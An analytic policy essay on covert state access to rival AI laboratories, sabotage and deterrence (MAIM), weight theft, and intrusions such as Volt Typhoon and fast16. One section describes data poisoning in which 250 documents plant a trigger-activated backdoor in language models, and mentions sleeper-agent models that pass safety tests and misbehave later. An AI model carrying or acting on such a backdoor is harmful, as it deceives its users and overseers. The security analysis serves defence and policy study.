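A government could demonstrate its access by doing some damage. Hendrycks and Khoja think it can use early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line when other communication has failed. But covert sabotage is a poor way to send a message. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps a saboteur hide. A laboratory whose model turns out badly may therefore blame its own engineers and try again. A laboratory that expects sabotage may make the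 opposite mistake and blame a foreign government for an ordinary failure, and its own government may retaliate for an attack that never happened. To avoid both mistakes, the saboteur would have to make the damage obvious. The defenders would then search the network and probably find the foothold.

### The temptation to use access before losing it

Since even a routine update can close a foothold, its holder may be tempted to act early. A small model shows when.

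A hypothetical government has a foothold in a rival laboratory. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the current project will produce a dangerous model, and it expects to know for certain in six months. Sabotage would do it 10 units of harm, through retaliation and lost intelligence, while failing to stop a dangerous model would do it 100. In this example, sabotage always works while the access lasts, and the government has no other way to stop the project.

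If S is the probability that the access lasts until the government knows, the expected losses are:

Acting now = 10

Waiting = 0.2 × [10S + 100(1 − S)]

Waiting is better as long as S, the chance that the access survives, is above about 56%. If the government has a 10% chance of losing its access each month, the access has a 59% chance of surviving a five-month wait, so the government would do better to wait. The chance of surviving a six-month wait is 53%, so the government would do better to sabotage the project immediately, even though there is an 80% chance that the project is harmless.

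| Situation | Chance that access survives | Expected loss from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government will know in three months | 73% | 6.9 | Wait |
| It will know in six months | 53% | 10.4 | Act now |
| Six months, but defenders are searching and the monthly risk is 25% | 18% | 16.8 | Act now |
| Six months, with two independent footholds | 78% | 6.0 | Wait |
| Six months, with an open attack available at a loss of 40 | 53% | 4.8 | Wait |

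A second foothold makes the intruder less likely to act, because losing one is no longer decisive. But it also makes the laboratory more likely to discover an intrusion and be alarmed. If intruders lose access only when defenders discover them, the chance that the laboratory finds at least one foothold in those six months rises from 47% to 72%.

The model's least realistic assumption is that sabotage always works, since a laboratory with clean backups can start again after the government has lost its foothold. If the laboratory recovers from half of all attacks, the expected loss over six months is 20 if the government acts now and about 16 if it waits, so it waits. Good backups therefore reduce the pressure to use access early, which is greatest where one act of sabotage would be decisive.

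### Whether striking first protects anyone

Arnold describes a second reason to act early. Each government may reason that appearing close to superintelligence would lead its rival to attack, and that it must therefore attack first. Each knows the other can reason this way, so fear on one side increases fear on the other. The economist Thomas Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

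The usual version of the problem assumes that the first strike disarms the enemy. Suppose that a government would count the destruction of its own AI project as a loss of 60 and sabotaging the rival as a loss of 10. If striking first reliably prevented the rival's attack, it would be worthwhile whenever the government thought an attack more than 17% likely. A nuclear power that could destroy its enemy's missiles on the ground would be in roughly this position.

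Sabotaging a training run damages the rival's AI project but leaves the rival's hackers and their footholds in place, so they can still respond in kind. If striking first does nothing to prevent the rival's attack, it only adds 10 to the government's expected loss. If it prevents the attack a quarter of the time, it is worthwhile only when the government thinks an attack is more than 67% likely. Arnold's spiral is therefore weaker between saboteurs than between missile forces. It would be stronger if the model being trained were the rival's best means of attacking networks, because sabotaging its training would then disarm the rival.

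False alarms are the more serious difficulty. In Arnold's example, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States then sabotages a harmless project, and China retaliates. American spies might also miss a new model design and fail to respond to a real breakthrough. Arnold notes that chips and data centers are easier to count than improvements in algorithms, which helped DeepSeek build its R1 model for much less than comparable American models cost. A laboratory might spread false information to make itself look further behind than it is.

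Better intelligence would reduce these errors, but much of it would have to come from spying inside the laboratories. Arnold warns that rivals might not tolerate this, and that an agent watching a laboratory's progress could easily take its research as well. Spying to prevent one kind of mistake would therefore make another kind more likely. In RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps similarly argues that the ambiguous period before AGI arrives increases the risk of miscalculation.

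### Whether the threat would deter

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that, even if intelligence were perfect, a government threatened with sabotage would have little to lose by continuing its project, because it would lose the project whether it gave in or was sabotaged. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the researcher David Abecassis likewise argues that the losses from sabotage would be too small to deter a determined state.

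Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful anyway. It could persuade the rival to avoid the riskiest methods, and it would force the rival to spend money on protection. If the rival pressed on, its intentions would at least be clear. These benefits are plausible, but they amount to delaying and observing a determined rival. Deterring one would require threatening something worse than the loss of the project, such as sanctions or an attack on something else the rival values, which would escalate the confrontation.

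The threat might also fail to convince because carrying out the sabotage would be dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance in AI to the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney add that the target could rebuild destroyed data centers or move the training elsewhere, in which case the attacker would face retaliation after gaining little.

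They list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They think four are clearly missing from the AI case: an unmistakable trigger, an attack the victim can see coming, certainty about who the attacker is, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether a state could still retaliate after an attack, whether its retaliation would succeed, and whether it would keep control of its own weapons.

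Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong test, because MAIM does not work by retaliation. They say it also does not need attribution, since a laboratory can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. That is correct for the decision to start a project, but attribution matters once sabotage has occurred. The victim's government may retaliate against the wrong country, and it cannot negotiate with a saboteur it cannot identify. The clear escalation ladder and the talks that are supposed to make MAIM stable both require governments to know who attacked them.

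They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines, because a recursion would be a clear enough reason to act and governments could work out the details in continuing talks. They note that laws often use imprecise terms such as "reasonable" and still influence behavior. That works partly because courts decide what such terms mean in disputed cases, and no court would settle a dispute between Washington and Beijing about whether research was fully autonomous. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI may advance gradually, with no single step that obviously justifies an attack. A laboratory can hand its research over to AI one task at a time, without an event like a blackout for both sides to react to.

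Even a clear line could be useless if AI development moves too fast. Abecassis argues that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. If they are right, a government would have time to act, but it could also keep looking for better evidence and risk the laboratory discovering its access before it acted.

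### Whether the danger comes from MAIM or from the race

In their broadest reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say their critics have blamed MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could lead to war whether or not anyone adopted their proposal. They expect that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. If so, covert access might serve as an alternative to bombing.

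This reply is partly persuasive, because states were breaking into one another's networks long before anyone proposed MAIM, and RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* also warns that the pursuit of AGI could itself trigger a conflict. But MAIM encourages governments to prepare more cyberattacks and discourages some forms of protection, which would increase the number of footholds ready for sabotage. It also encourages talks, inspections and a shared understanding of the escalation ladder, which would make misunderstandings less likely.

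A government can prepare cyberattacks alone and in secret, but inspections require its rival's cooperation. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that minimal forms of MAIM require no treaty and that the more stable forms include verification. States would therefore probably reach the less stable forms first, and they might never move beyond them.

Wildeford and Delaney find the original paper unclear on whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. A reader quoted in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a LessWrong discussion, complained that the paper presents things its authors want as inevitable. The distinction matters because a government that believes its rivals will inevitably prepare sabotage has a reason to do the same, as in the spiral Herz described.

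Other proposals try to reduce the stakes. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, so that the country could withstand a rival's breakthrough. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and assurance rather than threats of preventive war. A country that could survive falling behind would have less reason to sabotage a rival or to panic if it found an intruder.

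Officials' beliefs about the stakes seem to affect how far they would go. In RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought the first state to obtain AGI would gain a decisive advantage favored a more aggressive response. That response would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

### The CNAS report and attacks on data centers

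By late 2026, the idea of intervening against a rival's AI project had entered mainstream policy debate in Washington. On August 27, 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who works there and previously worked on national security in the Obama administration. Stokes does not predict when AGI will arrive, and he argues that possessing it would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth, military power or influence, and might fail.

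Two of the report's nine recommendations directly concern intrusion. The report advises the United States to hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. The other recommendations include diplomatic channels with China and better ways to track progress toward AGI, but not strikes on data centers.

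*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as saying that a state that had fallen behind could sabotage the leader's AGI through physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks such cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation." Officials who believed this would find it easier to approve an operation, even though their rival might disagree.

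Strikes received most of the attention after Stokes spoke at an online event in early September. According to the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒 (i-Media), in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), he said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to decide whether extreme measures were justified. He discussed measures ranging from diplomacy and espionage to physical attacks on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI, and acknowledged that such attacks could lead to general war.

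The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), reported criticism that a US think tank's proposal to attack Chinese data centers was extremely reckless and would turn technological competition into a shooting war. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat such an attack as a declaration of war. According to i-Media, he wanted China to retaliate against American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific and against targets in the United States itself. He said his aim was to deter an attack.

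Hu does not speak for the Chinese government, and his threat concerned military strikes, so it offers little guidance on how Beijing would respond to a foothold or an unexplained training failure. Still, it illustrates Wildeford and Delaney's point that a state can try to deter the saboteur. Chinese investigators who find an American intruder in a laboratory will also know that a former White House official has publicly discussed attacking such laboratories. During the dispute, the two governments were preparing their first formal talks on AI safety.

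In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attacks showed that a state at war would strike data centers, even in third countries. They are weaker evidence about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because Iran was attacking commercial facilities in an existing conflict, not trying to stop a rival from developing superintelligence. A preventive strike on China would also mean starting a conflict with a nuclear power.

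A government can bomb a data center without a foothold in its network, since it can find the building from the air, but choosing the right building is harder. To stop one dangerous training run and spare the data centers that only serve ordinary customers, the government would need to know which machines were doing the training. It might have to break into the laboratory's network to find out.

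## How access for observing a training run also permits theft and corruption

A government that wants to learn more than satellites can show has to go further into a laboratory. The further its intruders go, the more they can copy or alter, whether or not they intend to do either.

### From the power lines to the training controls

Physical evidence, such as a data center's power draw, requires the least access to a laboratory. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports estimates for eleven large AI data centers in the United States and China. Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws about 751 megawatts and runs the equivalent of some 471,000 high-end processors, while OpenAI and Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, draws about 295 megawatts. These figures show how large a training run a laboratory could attempt, but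 not whether it is attempting one. A state can gather them by satellite without copying anything from the laboratory or leaving anything for it to find.

A rival that has located a data center and identified the equipment it depends on also knows what to attack. In a 2025 study, Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI security, estimated that one attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year (Perrigo, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*). Gladstone redacted the details, so outsiders cannot check the figure. According to War on the Rocks (2025), the firm also described a way to reconstruct a small AI model's architecture, or internal design, from power signals alone.

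Measurements of that kind would probably require equipment near the chips, which may be easier to install than it sounds. Shah and Feldman (2026) warn in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that a tenant or technician in a shared data center could plant a listening device or swap in an altered part. A laboratory that found such a device would know that whoever planted it had been in the building and could also have damaged the machines.

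The next level of access is to business records. Chip orders and electricity contracts show what a laboratory will be able to train next year, and payroll files show who will do it. An intruder in the accounting system could copy all of this and perhaps delay a shipment, but could not copy or alter a model from there. A laboratory that discovered the intrusion would learn little from it, because ordinary criminals also break into accounting systems. A foreign intelligence service might also want the payroll files to identify employees to bribe or extort. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists both bribery and extortion among the ways to steal a model.

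In internal messages, researchers discuss which experiments worked, what the next model can do and how much of their work they have handed over to AI, but also security problems. A former OpenAI researcher told Gladstone about two weaknesses that would have let a foreign state steal the company's models. Someone had reported one of them on the internal messaging system, where it went unaddressed for months. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated. If the account is right, a spy reading those messages to track the company's progress could also have learned of a way to steal its weights. A lab that finds an intruder in its messages can reasonably guess that the motive was espionage, but it has to assume that the intruder now knows whatever the staff wrote about its defenses.

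Training logs record how quickly the model's errors are falling, how often machines fail and which settings the engineers chose. A competitor who copies the settings can skip some failed experiments, but the logs do not contain the model. Someone able to edit the logs could hide a fault from the engineers or invent one. Criminals have little use for a record of training errors, so an intruder in the logs probably works for a state or a competitor. The intruder's purpose is harder to infer, because a saboteur would also study the logs before acting.

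RAND notes that a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and that many employees need to know it. An intruder with permission to edit the code could alter every later run. The hackers who stole trade secrets from Google and other American companies in Operation Aurora could also alter source code, according to a 2010 *Wired* article that RAND cites. The weights are far larger than the architecture, at terabytes for a leading model. A victim who finds an intruder with access to the weights will think first of theft.

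The deepest access is control of the system that assigns work to the chips, feeds them data and restarts them after a fault. An intruder with this access can stop the run, change the data or delete the saved copies of the model, but learns little more than the logs would show. If a laboratory kept its controls separate from its records, an intruder's access to the controls would therefore be strong evidence of intended sabotage. It would be weaker evidence in the hypothetical case of the contractor's account, where a single login reached both.

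### Why copying a model differs from photographing a missile

Copying a model's weights transfers the capability itself, whereas a satellite photograph of a missile silo only gives a government information about its rival's forces. RAND puts the cost of training GPT-4 at a reported $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief would still need chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

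Some ways of observing a model are hard to separate from stealing it. A government that wants to know what an unreleased model can do may not trust the laboratory's own test results, and the surest check is to copy the model and test it on the government's own computers. Even questioning the model without copying it can become a form of theft through distillation, which RAND includes in its list of attacks. In distillation, someone collects a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them.

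A good response to an intruder who is only observing may be a poor response to theft or sabotage. Evicting the intruder stops the observation, but it comes too late if the weights have already been stolen. In that case, investigators may prefer to leave the intruder in place for a while to learn what was taken and where it went. If they suspect sabotage, waiting is dangerous because it gives the intruder more time to corrupt the training run.

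A state that expects to steal the finished model has a reason not to interfere with the training run before it ends, because it wants the run to succeed. This would restrain a government that mainly wanted to catch up more than one that feared its rival would use the model first, or one that had lost access to the weights but could still reach the training controls. Theft is also a serious loss for the victim. Officials who believed that a short lead in AI could be decisive might respond to losing it much as they would to sabotage.

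### How well laboratories protect their weights

RAND wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* to give laboratories and governments a common way to discuss theft. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 employees of frontier AI companies and six government information security specialists. They identified 38 kinds of attack, from exploiting outdated software to an armed break-in, and asked the experts how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. They used the answers to define five security levels, each with a list of protective measures.

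| Security level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | None specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking services | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight |

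In 2024, RAND judged that no laboratory could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI stood at or just below SL3. *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, a Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post, attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But the broad conclusion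 does not depend on anonymous sources. In 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protection of model weights to guard against non-state attackers. In an August 2026 risk report, the company called states that use novel chains of software flaws "out of scope" for its safeguards and added that no frontier developer met that standard.

The ratings are less informative about defenses against observation and sabotage. Faisal says the scale covers tampering as well as theft, but RAND's text limits it to stealing, copying or imitating the weights and leaves out poisoning training data. A laboratory could protect its weights well but its training data badly. An observer who only wants messages and logs may not have to get past the strongest defenses, because many more employees need access to those records than to the weights.

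Officials who have just found an intruder in a laboratory at SL3 can't assume that a state service that reached the logs failed to reach the weights, and they may not know how long it has been there. RAND notes that most intrusions by such groups last for years before anyone discovers them.

### What 250 poisoned documents can do

An intruder who can write to the training data might corrupt the model instead of stealing it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much data an attacker would have to control. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker would need a fixed share of the total, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

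The team trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. It scaled the training data with model size, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. It mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this data, each containing some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The team wanted to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a user types the trigger. Here, the model was meant to produce gibberish after the phrase and write normally without it.

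The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. The researchers measured success by comparing how unpredictable the models' text was with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 on their scale meant visibly damaged text, and the poisoned models exceeded 200. The absolute number of documents also mattered most when the researchers taught a different model to switch from English to German, and when they poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

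The experiments by Souly and colleagues are too limited to establish Help Net Security's conclusion that contaminating a rival's data is a low-cost method of sabotage. A model with 13 billion parameters is small compared with a frontier model, and producing gibberish on command is a simple behavior to teach. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted early would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. They also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and they say that they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

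More importantly for a rival government, the poisoned models still worked. Such an attack would suit a state that wanted a hidden way to influence a competitor's model after release, but it would do little to delay the competitor, because it would not stop a training run or make the finished model less capable. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* raises that possibility of hidden influence for models meant for American defense or infrastructure, citing experiments in which "sleeper agent" models passed safety tests and misbehaved later.

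An attacker can poison training data without an intrusion by publishing malicious text on the public web, where laboratories collect much of their text. An intruder, however, can add documents after the laboratory has filtered its data.

The finding matters most for a laboratory that has discovered a spy with permission to edit the data. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens. If the laboratory had kept a protected digital fingerprint of every file, it could establish that nobody had changed anything. Without one, it would have to search for an alteration that small and could never be quite certain that there was none. Even if the spy had altered nothing, the laboratory might abandon a sound model, or its government might forbid the armed forces to use it.

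### Damage that passes for malfunction

Stuxnet, the best-known example of sabotage built to escape notice, changed the speed of Iran's uranium centrifuges while the operators saw normal readings. Engineers whose machines break for no visible reason will suspect poor parts or workmanship, which lets the saboteur continue. According to The Hacker News (2026), Stuxnet's architecture later became the foundation for Duqu, a program for stealing information. An investigator who recognized the shared design would therefore learn something about who wrote a program, but not whether it was meant to spy or to destroy.

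An older program called fast16 is a closer parallel to sabotaging a training run, because it corrupted calculations rather than machinery. It dates from 2005, but security researchers first described it publicly in April 2026. Zetter, in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, explains that it interfered with software for simulating weapons explosions. It waited until the simulated uranium core was close to a runaway chain reaction, then replaced the pressure figures with lower ones. The engineers would have concluded that their design did not work. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, considers the program almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, for use against Iran.

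Careful engineers repeat a surprising calculation on another computer. The saboteurs who wrote fast16 seem to have anticipated this. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) reports that the program spread by itself so that machines across a whole facility would produce equivalent errors. Symantec's *Fast16* found 101 rules for altering two simulation programs, in nine or ten groups that each matched a different version of the software. The saboteurs had apparently tracked which versions their targets were using and kept adjusting the attack to match, which would have required continuing surveillance.

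SentinelOne calls fast16 a harbinger of attacks on very expensive computing of national importance, and a frontier training run fits that description. A saboteur might find such a run easier to corrupt than a calculation with a checkable answer, because nobody knows in advance exactly how good a model should be. But laboratories watch the error rate throughout a run and compare it with forecasts based on smaller models, so a large loss of quality would show up early. To go unnoticed, a saboteur would have to keep the damage small enough to pass for an ordinary disappointing result, which limits the harm.

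*A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, by the Chinese security firm Antiy, describes fast16 as a full military operation rather than just intelligence gathering. As its title indicates, it treats even SentinelOne's disclosure as a display of strength. Analysts who take that view are unlikely to assume that an American foothold in a Chinese laboratory is benign.

### Malfunction that passes for damage

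Large training runs break down constantly even without sabotage. Meta (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 chips, or nearly eight a day, and attributed most of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. In a few cases, chips returned wrong results without any error message, which is roughly what fast16 was built to make computers do. Runs can also go badly because of poor choices of data or settings that nobody identifies until much later.

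Such trouble looks different once investigators have found a foothold. Suppose that one run in five disappoints for ordinary reasons that the engineers can't explain, and that a saboteur would produce an unexplained disappointment four times in five. The officials in the case of the contractor's account give the intruder a 10% chance of being a saboteur. If the run then goes badly, the probability becomes:

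P(saboteur | bad run) = (0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 31%

That is just under the 33% threshold at which those officials would have responded to an attack, even on the lower of their two estimates of the harm it could do. Yet in about seven of ten such cases, the laboratory would have had a spy and an unrelated bad run. The two are often discovered together because a laboratory looks harder for intruders after a run fails, and a laboratory that interests several foreign services may well find some.

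Better diagnosis would reduce false alarms, but the laboratory's government would take each remaining alarm more seriously. If the engineers could explain half of the ordinary failures, only one in ten unsabotaged runs would fail without explanation, and fewer spies would be suspected of sabotage. In the cases that remained unexplained, however, the probability of sabotage would rise to 47%.

### Whether intruders could show that they are only watching

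Using read-only accounts would only partly reassure a victim that a rival state was just watching its training run. Investigators can check an account's permissions, and if it has only ever had read access, the intruder has not used it to corrupt the run. But intruders can expand their permissions later, and investigators can't be sure that they have found every foothold.

Even when officials can't tell what an intruder intends, they can use the intruder's level of access to judge how much time they have before an attack. An intruder who can only read the logs must still break into the control system before stopping the run, and may fail or be caught trying, while one who already has control can stop the run as soon as they are ordered to.

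Theft is a separate difficulty, since anyone who can read the weights can copy them. The size of the files makes theft easier to rule out. If an intruder sent home 10 megabytes of logs a day for the eleven weeks of the hypothetical case, the total would be 770 megabytes, less than a thousandth of a one-terabyte model. Investigators with reliable traffic records could conclude that the weights had not left by that route.

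A laboratory could let logs out while making the model harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave. At 10 kilobytes a second, a day's logs would take about 17 minutes to send and a one-terabyte model more than three years. RAND includes hardware-enforced limits of this kind at SL4, though its experts argued heatedly over whether they work and how much they would hinder legitimate use. The limits would not protect the laboratory's methods, because a description of a new training technique may be smaller than a day's logs.

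The laboratory's network design would provide the most dependable signal of whether an intruder intended to watch or sabotage the run. If the logs went to a separate computer over a link that physically carries data in only one direction, an intruder on that computer could follow the run but could not affect it from there. An intrusion confined to the log computer would then suggest observation, while one in the control system would suggest sabotage. The laboratory would have to pay for this arrangement and leave useful information where a foreign service could most safely read it. The service would have to accept records that the laboratory could falsify before sending them out.

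## Volt Typhoon and other footholds found in infrastructure

Power and water companies often keep their office computers on one network and the machines that run pumps and switches on another, so an intruder's location can be evidence of its purpose. American agencies used this kind of evidence when they judged that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that broke into American infrastructure for years, had placed its footholds there for attack and not for spying. This is the best-documented case of a government reaching that judgment about footholds in its country's networks.

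### From the first warnings to late 2026

Microsoft and the cybersecurity authorities of five allied countries published the first warnings about Volt Typhoon on May 24, 2023. Microsoft's *Volt Typhoon targets US critical infrastructure with living-off-the-land techniques* dated the group's activity to mid-2021 and reported targets in Guam, a US island territory with large military bases, and elsewhere in the United States. Microsoft noted that the group usually spied, but judged with only "moderate confidence" that this campaign sought the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. The governments' advisory, which Lostri (2023) summarized, warned that the group was "living off the land," or using the administration tools already on a victim's computers instead of bringing its own programs.

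By February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA and the FBI were more certain of Volt Typhoon's purpose. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024) concludes with high confidence that the group was pre-positioning itself to disrupt infrastructure in a major crisis or conflict. The group had entered organizations mainly in communications, energy, transportation and water, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years.

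The group typically got in through a flaw in a firewall or similar device, obtained an administrator's password, and copied the database of all users' scrambled passwords to crack later. It could then log in like an employee. In some cases it may have avoided logging in outside working hours, since logins at those hours gave away the intruder in the hypothetical case of the contractor's account. At one water utility, the intruders spent nine months moving between servers until they reached one next to the control systems. That server held saved connections to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. The agencies reported that the intruders listed these connections but did not report that they used them.

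One of the few publicly named victims is the electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, which serves two small towns. According to WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon's Breach* (2025), the utility noticed the breach shortly before Thanksgiving 2023, and investigators found that the group had been inside since February. SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* reports that the intruders stole information about the control systems. They had entered through a year-old firewall flaw, but according to MITRE's *Dark Reading*, the separation between the utility's networks kept them out of the control network. Much of this information comes from a case study by Dragos, a security company whose products the utility was installing at the time. The study promotes those products, but its account of the intruders' interests agrees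 with the government's.

In December 2023, US officials obtained a court's permission to delete Volt Typhoon's malicious software from hundreds of home and small-office routers in the United States. The hackers had been sending their traffic through this botnet, a network of hijacked devices, to hide that it came from China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*.

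The group had already begun to build a replacement. *Silent Train* (October 2026), by the telecommunications company Lumen, describes chains of hijacked devices that the company's researchers first saw in November 2023, just before the takedown. Zetter (2026) explains in *Silent Train* that the hackers use each chain for a single entry and then discard it. They can assemble a new one in less than two minutes. Michael Horka, who led the research, told Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, that the operation is hard to disrupt because "there isn't one network to take down." Lumen has notified hundreds of victims over three years. Sources told DiMolfetta (2026), in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, that the victims included Energy Department facilities.

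### How the agencies inferred the purpose

The agencies reasoned first from the choice of targets. A foreign intelligence service has little to learn from a small town's water company, but such a company may supply a military base or a port. The agencies noted that some of the smaller victims provided critical services to larger organizations or important locations.

Illustrative numbers show how much the choice of target can matter. Suppose again that officials start by giving a foreign intruder a 10% chance of preparing an attack and a 90% chance of collecting information. Suppose too that services preparing attacks choose small utilities in 40% of their operations, while services collecting information choose them in only 2%. Finding the intruder in a small utility then raises the probability of attack preparation to:

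P(attack | utility) = (0.4 × 0.1) ÷ (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9) = 69%

The other evidence was the intruders' behavior. Spies who want information usually keep taking it, but once these intruders had working passwords, they did very little except explore the network. They seemed mostly to want to be able to return, and they came back over the years to copy the password database again, apparently to keep their access current. At one victim, they probably took it from three servers over four years. They also tried the manufacturers' default passwords on control equipment. The documents they copied included diagrams of relays, switchgear and the systems that supervise them, which would help someone planning to shut the equipment down.

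The agencies' argument that Volt Typhoon was preparing for disruption rather than espionage is strong, but parts of it are weaker than they look. Their advisory cites industry reports that the group did not steal data after taking passwords, but it also describes intruders deleting logs to conceal what they had done, so investigators may have missed some thefts. The agencies may also have relied on secret intelligence about the group's orders, so outsiders can't tell how confident they would have been from the published evidence alone.

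Later evidence makes the contrast with espionage less clear. The victims Lumen identified include defense contractors, government networks, satellite communications providers and universities with military ties, all of which are worth spying on. Horka told Zetter that the hackers had taken documents about military operations, and that he thought they were combining espionage with pre-positioning. He agreed with the government about the pre-positioning partly because the victims were concentrated in Hawaii, California and Texas, which support American operations in the Pacific.

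Researchers also classify the campaign in different ways. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) calls it a long-running espionage campaign that analysts assessed to be pre-positioning. In August 2026, US authorities seized the tools of another Chinese operation, which had reached the Energy Department and power companies. *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* (Kapko, 2026) described it as espionage that had gone undetected for more than eight years. The trade publication Utility Dive covered the same case for electricity companies under the headline *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026). A power company's engineer and a diplomat could easily draw different conclusions from those headlines about what had happened.

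Volt Typhoon rarely left programs that investigators could analyze for evidence of its intent. It maintained access mainly with valid passwords, and investigators can't tell from a password whether the person using it intends to read a diagram or open a circuit breaker.

### China's denials and the Geneva meeting

Chinese officials had usually blamed the intrusions on a criminal group, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*. In a series of 2024 reports, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center called Volt Typhoon an American invention. It also accused US agencies of disguising their own hacking as the work of other countries, which would make the evidence against China a false flag.

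China has made a similar accusation. In October 2025, its Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's official time. Communications, finance and the power grid rely on accurate time signals. The ministry said that the hackers had tried to reach a high-precision timing system in preparation for disabling it. American agencies had likewise concluded that Volt Typhoon was preparing for disruption, but the ministry published less evidence that outsiders could check.

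Chinese and American officials discussed the intrusions at a half-day meeting in Geneva in December 2024. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the meeting the following April, relying on current and former American officials. *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* (Paganini, 2025) quotes the Journal's account. Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in China's Foreign Ministry, indicated that the infrastructure hacks resulted from American military support for Taiwan. Neither he nor his colleagues said directly that China was responsible, but the Americans took his remarks as confirmation that it was, and as a warning to stay out of a conflict over the island.

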